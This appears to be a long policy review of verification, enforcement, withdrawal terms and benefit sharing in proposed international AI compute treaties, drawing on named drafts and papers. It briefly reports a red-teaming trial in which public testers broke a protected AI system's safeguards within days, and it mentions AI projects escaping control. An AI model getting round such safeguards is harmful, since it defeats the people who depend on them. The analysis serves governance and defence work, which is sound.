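Suppose a site runs 20,000 H100-class chips for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, and inspectors confirm 95 percent of the work. The unconfirmed 720,000 chip-hours could supply about 10²⁴ FLOP if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That would be enough to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but only 1 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap. Confirming 95 percent of the work could therefore be enough to enforce the higher cap but not the lower one.

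To confirm the declared work, inspectors could rerun parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data it used between copies.
2. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random.
3. They repeat the training from the copy at the start of each interval and check that it produces the next copy.

If a developer had falsified 1 percent of the intervals, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. For a run with 10,000 intervals, the checks would take about 3 percent of the original computing.

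The statistics are encouraging, but the practical problems are large. The rerun has to take place on a cluster that both governments trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors must also accept a near match, because rounding differs slightly between runs. Researchers still need tests to detect data and code designed to pass the check dishonestly.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a major machine learning conference, proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The record would be raw evidence of how the site used its chips, but inspectors would need other methods to decide whether that use was permitted.

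Another option is to make large training runs impractical at sites without permission for them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when many such groups of chips train one model together. Inspectors would have to examine the equipment but not the code. Al Ramiah and colleagues question how long this will remain useful, because newer training methods need far less communication.

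Chips could also produce evidence of what they run. Some already have a secure mode that runs only approved programs and signs the result, so an inspector could test a model without seeing its weights. AISI has piloted such confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But the secure modes Ansari reviewed worked on only one chip at a time, and a frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

A meter that counted a chip's operations would be even more useful for enforcing a compute cap. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then chip production may be less concentrated. Governments that want this option in the 2030s would probably have to start funding the research now.

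No chip is likely to withstand a determined state with a specialised laboratory. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to, because opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive. Tampering only needs to leave traces that an inspector can find later, as it does with the IAEA's seals. A flaw inserted at the design stage or in the factory is a greater worry, since it could affect a whole production run. This would complicate a treaty between the United States and China, because each would have to trust chips that the other had designed or made.

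### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips might be hidden. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This figure is probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI puts Google's quarter of the total at around 5 million H100s. In that unit, a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but it had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the total, or about 3 million.

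That leaves 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of them to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This gives a very rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

A government could do better than Epoch AI, which used public sources and looked only for large facilities. But the figures may understate the problem. They show who owns a chip, not where it is or what it does, and the figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the totals are estimates based mainly on chip makers' revenue, reported prices and analysts' research.

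Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed by 10,000 H100-class chips. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment, often with towers that look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

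The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it, which is a very small number to judge from. A well-funded intelligence agency may be able to find smaller sites, so the figure shows what is possible with open research and is not a hard limit.

Electricity records have a similar limit. By one 2023 estimate, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate individually. It had 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other commercial customers use roughly that much power.

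All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They stress that detecting secret facilities needs much more study. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies matter most here, because a big site needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

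Inspectors can also use public information. The IAEA has a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they cover. Krawec recommends a public version for AI and considers it highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without the consent of any government or company. It would have gaps, but it could give inspectors a list of places to ask about.

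If inspectors successfully tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones mainly when the agreement began. Old chips would slowly wear out or become obsolete. If the agreement started before the tracking worked, the number of chips they had to find would keep growing.

### How a low threshold changes the search

The level of the cap determines how small a hidden cluster inspectors have to find. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. A site with 10,000 of these chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, therefore performs

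10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

or about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. It would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 3 days for 10²⁴. The caps in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP:

| Cap on a training run | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Time for 1,000 chips | Time for 100 chips | Chips that would need a full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
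| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | About 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | About 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | About 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years | About 80,000 |

Under a cap of 10²⁶, a violator whose site was just too small for satellites to detect would have to run it for most of a year to exceed the limit. During that time, an employee might talk or someone might question the electricity bill. If the cap were 10²⁴, the violator would exceed it at the same site in three days, before inspectors could get there.

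To ensure that breaking a 10²⁴ cap would take at least a year, inspectors would have to find every cluster of more than about 80 chips, few enough to fit in a single container. If a million chips are unaccounted for, they could form more than 12,000 such clusters. Enforcing a low cap would therefore depend almost entirely on tracking chips, backed by informants, and chips sold before tracking began would remain a problem for years.

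Two trends make the search harder. Faster chips fit more computing into a building of the same size. If new chips did twice as much work for the same power, a 10-megawatt site would reach any of these limits in half the time. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites over ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, though it is unclear whether the method can work for the most advanced models. If it can, inspectors would have to consider the combined size of many small sites.

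### Whether physical access can replace missing technology

Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research. They still think governments could verify many agreements soon, because physical access "can often substitute" for technology that does not exist yet. For example, inspectors can count chips every week instead of using an electronic location check, and can confirm in person that switched-off chips stay off.

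The argument is strongest for verifying location and shutdowns. It is weaker for a site that keeps operating, because checking its work requires access to the code, data or model. Physical access is therefore a good substitute under a broad halt, but a poorer one under a rule that permits most work.

Giving inspectors access to code and models exposes the developer's most valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman blame this trade-off between verification and security for the rarity of arms control. Inspectors could reduce the risk by working on a sealed cluster that releases only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Declarations of who owns which data centres are less sensitive. They might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

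The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the cap. Keeping two inspectors at a site day and night takes about ten people, allowing for shifts and holidays, so covering every data centre above 10 megawatts would take between about 3,000 and 13,000 inspectors, using the 2023 estimate. That is a large organisation, but it would cost little compared with the data centres themselves. Covering every site above 0.1 megawatts would take 100,000 to 300,000 inspectors. These figures are too high in that many data centres contain few or no AI chips and cameras could replace some of the staff, but the number of large sites has presumably grown since 2023.

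Sovereignty may be the hardest objection to answer. Foreign inspectors can enter a data centre only if its government lets them in. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, but they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical ones do. A remote off-switch would need no inspectors on site, but whoever controlled it could shut down another country's computing, and at present that would probably be the United States. The IAEA has no comparable power over nuclear plants. Many countries may find visiting inspectors easier to accept than a switch controlled from abroad. One proposal would require several governments to approve certain training runs before they could proceed, but nobody has worked out the details.

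## Responding to violations and withdrawals

Suppose inspectors find that a data centre in a member country has trained a model with three times the computation a treaty allows. Someone then has to rule that this was a breach, choose a response and carry it out, perhaps while the country's government denies the violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, covers these decisions in some detail.

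### From suspicion to finding

Under the draft, a dispute can go through four steps:

1. A member raises its concern with the other government. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.
3. The Council can call a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site.
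4. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend sabotage or military action.

An accused government that used all the time it was allowed could keep inspectors out until at least the sixth day. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips would reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in only three days. Searching vehicles might stop someone from driving the chips away, but not from sending the finished model over the internet.

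The Council can call a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty would need a similar rule to inspect its two most important members without their consent. Even that rule may not be enough, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

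Evidence will often be ambiguous. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 200 data centres, two of which are breaking the rules. Their methods flag 90 percent of violators but also 5 percent of innocent sites. They will raise about 12 alarms, each with only a 15 percent chance of being real. If an independent inspection with the same accuracy also points to a violation, the probability rises to about 77 percent. A 15 percent chance justifies an inspection but nothing harsher, and even 77 percent would be a poor basis for an air strike.

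The owner could be required to switch off the suspected chips while inspectors check. If a chip earns $2 an hour, idling 10,000 of them for a week would cost the owner about $3.4 million in lost income, which the members could reimburse if the inspectors found nothing.

### The ladder of responses

| Response | Who carries it out | Who bears the cost | Would it work against the United States or China? |
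|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The governments concerned | Almost nobody | Yes, but either could give evasive answers |
| Extra inspections | The treaty's inspectors | The inspected company, through delays and exposed secrets | Only if its government let them in |
| Switching off or surrendering chips | The violator's own government | The owner of the chips and its customers | Only if its government cooperated, unless other countries held a key |
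| Loss of chip supplies | Countries that make chips or chip-making machines | The violator's AI industry, and suppliers that lose sales | Partly against China; hardly against the United States, which controls much of the supply chain |
| Trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans | National governments | Businesses and consumers in both places | Possibly, but it would retaliate |
| Sabotage or military force | Governments with the means | Both countries, and many others if a war follows | Physically possible, with a risk of nuclear war |

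For the last step, the draft lets any member act alone if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. No veto can therefore protect a great power, but each government judges its own evidence. Force is meant to be a last resort. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise after losing a data centre to an air strike.

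To restore compliance, a violator has to give up what it gained. Inspectors can confirm that a country has surrendered its chips but not that it has deleted every copy of a prohibited model, so they would have to keep watching its large clusters.

A government that cannot comply needs help. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss its deadline for ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals. The other members of the Montreal Protocol called for limits on their export, and foreign donors helped pay to close the Russian factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

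### Treaties that enforce themselves

In a self-enforcing agreement, every member does better by staying than by leaving, even without a court or police force.

The economist Scott Barrett showed in the 1990s how hard such agreements are to achieve. A simplified version of his argument has 100 identical countries. A country that holds back gives up 3.5 and provides every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Four countries that hold back together each gain 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would lose by continuing, so the agreement would collapse and the country that left would lose its 0.5. But a fifth country would get 4 by staying out and only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining. The treaty therefore stops at four members, although each country would gain 96.5 if all 100 joined.

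Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each country loses 0.1 for every country it can no longer trade with. Once 63 countries have joined, any country still outside does better by joining. With fewer members, the threat of losing trade is too weak to make joining worthwhile, so the agreement has to start with a large group.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. It took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had joined. From 1990 members could not import the chemicals from non-members, and later bans covered exports to non-members and imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could prove they were meeting the protocol's limits were exempt. Members had a reason to enforce the bans,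 because production could otherwise have moved to countries without limits. Nearly every country joined, so members seldom had to enforce them.

Barrett's explanation differs from that of the research cited by Downs and colleagues, which suggested that polluters were already willing to make most of the cuts. Both could be right, since the cuts may have been cheap for the countries that led, while the trade measures discouraged the rest from taking over the business.

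Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar incentive, allowing sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to members but not to non-members. They are more cautious about the equipment, because a country could join, build chip factories and then leave. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory could keep making new ones. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the draft's commentary suggests that members could stop this too.

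A chip ban would fail if smugglers could supply enough chips for a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computation at which a policy stops working. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, which together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six days but would need about 19 months for 10²⁶.

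The ban is more vulnerable to the withdrawal of one of its organisers. An American withdrawal would remove much of the chip supply that the other members were threatening to withhold, whereas no single country could have taken most of the ozone treaty's trade with it by leaving.

### Keys to each other's chips

Members could instead give each other power over their chips before any dispute begins. One design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would add secure hardware that makes a chip follow agreed rules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the rules could change only if enough members of a group named in advance approved. All parties would also have to trust that the hardware contained no secret way to spy on or control the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists ways for rivals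 to build this trust, such as collaborating on a new design or combining redundant designs.

The commentary to Scher and colleagues' draft describes two ways to use such hardware as a penalty. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's large clusters. Or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, so a country that left the treaty would lose the use of its chips when the approval ran out. Without any special hardware, members could also put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them. The draft requires none of these measures.

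Suppose five governments each hold a key, and every AI chip needs a new approval each month. If all five must approve, any one of them can shut down everyone's AI, perhaps over an unrelated quarrel. If only three must approve, a violator among the five can keep its chips running with the support of two allies.

Shared keys are the only response short of force that could stop a great power that refuses to cooperate, because it would have agreed to them years earlier. They would also be dangerous in a crisis, because a government might use them to shut down its rival's data centres at the start of a war. That would also harm hospitals and banks that relied on those chips. A country that feared this would want to secretly keep some unlocked chips.

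*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that even a partial version would be useful, but acknowledges significant technical challenges. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke assumes that governments will not have such keys, and expects that a great power's main reason to comply would then be its reputation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on the most severe responses. It predicts that governments will sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seems likely to give the rival total dominance or to escape the rival's control. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In its simplest form, MAIM requires no treaty, finding of a breach or vote.

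The attacks would escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities, giving the rival a chance to back down at each step. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to discuss their triggers and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

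*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat is realistic because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most labs have lax security. It adds that governments would be tempted to attack with or without a doctrine, so it is better to agree on warnings and limits first.

**Unclear triggers.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the institute behind the draft treaty, objects that a rival could approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Progress in 2026 supports this objection. According to METR, AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research, yet there was no obvious moment when it crossed a line.

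Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more precisely a trigger is defined, for example as a test score, the less closely it matches the real danger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact triggers. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But such an attack would at least be a single, visible event.

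**Detection.** Spies can count chips and data centres, but these may be poor measures of AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because better algorithms had made it cheap to train. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a large new cloud service for a bid for dominance and attack it. Rival countries might also strike early because each expected the other to.

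How much time a rival would have to react depends on the speed of AI progress. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that very fast progress could leave China no time to react, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. If the process took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest, China would have both a reason and the time to act.

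Sabotage may only delay an AI project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can often go back to the last good one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay may not deter a government that expects to win total dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might continue, but argue that it would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

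**Escalation.** In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War stayed fairly stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM threatens a first strike. Mazarr also doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better computer security could leave missiles as the only threat, a very unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself.

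Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that each make its own society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. These measures would reduce the temptation to strike first, but some conflict with arms control. For example, Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it much harder for inspectors to find.

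Like the other responses in the table, sabotage enforces an agreed rule least well against a great power that can retaliate. It is more credible against a smaller country, or as a background threat that makes great powers more willing to accept inspections.

### Leaving lawfully

A government that no longer wants to comply may be able to withdraw without breaking any rule. Finke surveyed eight agreements, counting the two ozone treaties as one:

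| Agreement | Notice required | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, after which the treaty ended for everyone | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (1985 and 1987) | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
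| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | Nobody |

Most of the arms control treaties have an exit clause for "extraordinary events". Omitting it makes leaving harder but not impossible. Under the general law of treaties, a country can normally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if all the parties consent, or if they intended or implied a right to leave. It can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, though the conditions are strict. Finke thinks a country might meet them if an outsider suddenly became able to build more advanced AI than the members.

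That possibility also explains why Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI treaty. If a country outside the treaty gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre, the members need to be free to respond before it is ready. Finke therefore based the notice period on the record construction time for a frontier data centre, about four months. This would be shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

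A four-month notice period gives more protection to a member that wants to leave than to the remaining members. A leading country would already have large data centres for running permitted models. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run within a month of leaving, so the others would have about five months' warning from the time it gave notice.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Miotti and Wasil, requires six months' notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, and the departing country must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. The country could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make withdrawal much safer for everyone else, but a government that believed its supreme interests were in danger would be unlikely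 to give up its chips. Strict exit terms may also discourage countries from joining.

### When the limits should end

None of the eight agreements says that it will end once it has achieved its purpose. An AI treaty needs such a rule more than most, because limits on training also hold back useful technology. Finke distinguishes ending the treaty from relaxing it, for example by raising the compute cap in stages, and rates several possible conditions. Accuracy here means how well a condition tracks whether AI development has become safe:

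| Condition | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free to decide | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety, for example as judged by experts | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

A fixed term is simple, but companies could spend its last year stockpiling chips and lobbying against renewal. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive during the term as algorithms improve.

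Expert approval addresses the actual danger, but governments might disagree with experts about which risks matter, and nobody has settled what evidence should be enough. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days.

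Withdrawal for extraordinary events lets one country protect itself, but has little to do with safety. If other countries also leave, the treaty may end in practice.

Finke recommends combining the three. The limits would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The conditions would need the member governments' agreement, and any member could leave the treaty at four months' notice. If the governments did not agree within five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

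The weak point of Finke's plan is that the limits would lapse if members agreed on nothing, even with alignment still unsolved. A country that wanted to race would only have to refuse an extension. Keeping the limits until everyone agreed to lift them would be safer, but it would let one cautious or self-interested member hold back all the others indefinitely. Negotiators could choose something in between, such as letting the limits continue unless a large majority, including both the United States and China, voted to relax them.

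## Sharing the benefits to bring countries in

Strict penalties and exit terms may put countries off joining an AI agreement, so its founders may also have to offer them something. People call for benefit sharing for two reasons. One is to reward countries for accepting rules by giving them access to models or chips, which has to stop if they break the rules. The other is fairness, the view that poorer countries should get a share of what AI produces because they need it and bear risks they did not create. On that view, cutting them off would defeat the purpose. One programme can serve both aims, but a fund that never withholds money gives its donors no leverage.

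### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the UN General Assembly. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, the future IAEA, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. Article IV of the NPT later recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for members that keep their promises about weapons. It also commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge where they can, with particular regard for developing countries.

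The bargain has been ambiguous ever since. In *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, the American official Ford (2018) presented the agency's aid as something developing countries gain from the rules against nuclear weapons, but a government can answer that it is claiming a right under Article IV.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme sends experts, trains staff and supplies equipment for uses such as cancer treatment and pest control. It is a weak incentive to join the NPT, because members of the agency can receive this help without joining the treaty, as Pakistan has for decades.

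Nuclear aid meant for peaceful use can also help a country build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to tighten their export rules.

Enrichment plants are a particular problem because they can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) described renewed proposals to limit their spread, including guaranteed fuel supplies and a "Gold Standard" for American nuclear cooperation agreements. The United Arab Emirates accepted such an agreement in 2009 and promised not to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

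The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan can supply countries with low-enriched uranium without requiring them to give up enrichment. Since 2019 it has held about 90 tonnes, roughly one full load for a large reactor. A country can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons and it cannot find fuel elsewhere. It must also have a full safeguards agreement and be in good standing with the inspectors. Donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, the United States and the European Union, provided about $150 million for the bank.

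No country drew on the bank in its first five years, perhaps because its existence was reassurance enough or because the commercial market already worked well. The bank did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium.

### Whether nuclear aid led to weapons programmes

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as processing uranium and making fuel. The paper compiled data on the agency's projects and compared them statistically with countries' decisions since 1972 to pursue nuclear weapons. Earlier research had studied nuclear assistance between countries but had left out the IAEA's programme, the most widely available source.

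This doesn't prove that the aid caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for fuel-cycle projects, and researchers can control for a country's wealth or enemies more easily than for its secret intentions. Few countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1972, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the result. The finding also doesn't count against sending radiotherapy machines.

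Other scholars doubt that civilian help is so dangerous. Hymans (2011) argued that it can seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons, and used Yugoslavia under Tito as a case study. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that energy programmes add technical capacity but also bring political pressures against building weapons. Outsiders are more likely to notice a weapons effort in a country with a civilian programme, and sanctions hurt more when its power stations depend on foreign suppliers. Those pressures exist largely because governments worried about proliferation and acted to prevent it.

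In AI, sharing chips and training methods would be closest to fuel-cycle aid, while sharing an application that reads X-rays would be more like supplying a radiotherapy machine. Separating the two kinds of aid is harder than in nuclear technology, because the same general-purpose model may help both a doctor and someone planning a cyberattack.

### What countries could share

The fullest survey of the choices is by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They divide them into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The options differ in what the giver loses and in whether it could take the benefit back after a violation:

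| What is shared | What it gives away | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model access over the internet | Running costs, and a chance for some users to misuse the model | Yes, within hours |
| Open model weights | Control over every copy | No |
| Rented computing power | Scarce chips that could also train a model | Yes |
| Chips delivered to the recipient | The means to train and run models independently | Only by cutting off replacements |
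| Skills | Know-how, and some of the giver's own experts' time | No |
| Training data and methods | Trade secrets | No |
| Revenue | Money, which the recipient can spend on anything | Only future payments |

**Model access** is the easiest benefit to use as an incentive, but price is a barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. People who are offline would also benefit little from access, and only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023.

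**Computing power** is more flexible, since a country can use it to train a model, adapt an existing one or run a public service. A provider that rents it out through the cloud can adjust or cut off the supply, and may be able to check what customers are running. Placing the chips in the recipient's own data centre makes the recipient more independent but leaves the provider with less control.

**Skilled workers** are hard to keep in the countries that need them. In 2022, only one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. Dennis and colleagues therefore want training programmes to come with attractive local jobs. They also warn that each resource may be of little use alone, because a country needs engineers to use the chips and data for the engineers to work with.

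Sharing revenue doesn't directly give other countries dangerous capabilities, and people can spend the money on whatever they need most. But deciding who should receive it is difficult. Corrupt officials may take payments made to governments, while paying citizens directly lets foreigners decide how to distribute a large sum in another country.

### The Windfall Clause and Chips for Peace

Two of the best-known proposals show the difference between fairness and incentive. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, which could be a noticeable fraction of world economic output.

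Suppose the threshold were 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year, and a company owed 20 percent of any profit above it. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would then owe $160 billion, roughly what rich countries give in official aid each year. The main advantage of asking early is that the promise costs a company almost nothing when it makes it, because no company has ever earned that much.

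A trust, an international body or independent charities could distribute the money. The recipients would not have to promise anything, so the clause would share wealth but give nobody a reason to obey a safety rule. The clause is also only as strong as the contract behind it. Dennis and colleagues explain that OpenAI began with a similar idea, a cap on investors' returns with any excess going to its non-profit. The company removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

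*Chips for Peace* is much closer to a trade. Members would negotiate the safety standards together, and O'Keefe wants the likely recipients "in the driver's seat" in deciding which kinds of benefit would be attractive. Each could choose from a menu, which might include computing capacity reserved for running models. In return, a recipient would accept the same duties as every other member, including safety laws that the others could check, and would have to protect powerful models from theft.

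The benefits would have to be generous, because helping to keep chips and dangerous models from outsiders could be expensive for a country that trades heavily with an outsider such as China. O'Keefe also expects China to offer technological aid with fewer conditions, and acknowledges that many people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short of their promises.

### Regional pools of processors

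Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. Many of their governments cannot test or run a frontier model.

Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. The summit's non-binding Call to Action urged more investment in the Global South's AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no funding amounts, host countries or dates for the pools.

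African governments were already discussing something similar. In October, Nigeria proposed that African countries pool their computing resources so that researchers could do work too large for any one country (Whitehead (2026), *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). The same month, the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, agreed to work together on African AI, with access to computing as a priority (Whitehead (2026), *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*).

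The obvious obstacle to sharing the benefits is money. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI for developing countries with a target of $3 billion. Nine months later, the Bridgetown Call still appealed for investment.

At 2025 prices, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. That is roughly half a percent of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate. If the chips were divided equally among five regions, each region would get about 19,000, which many countries would have to share.

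A pool of that size could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about five months, or a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a day and a half, so a treaty with a low cap would still have to cover it. One shared site would be easier to monitor than dozens of small national ones, and several governments would have a reason to keep it within the rules.

Donors' leverage would depend on who owned the pool. If a foreign cloud company ran it, the company's government could cut a country off immediately. If the region owned the chips, donors could only refuse to replace them as they aged. Regional ownership would therefore give countries more independence but less incentive to comply with the standards.

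### What a country would lose

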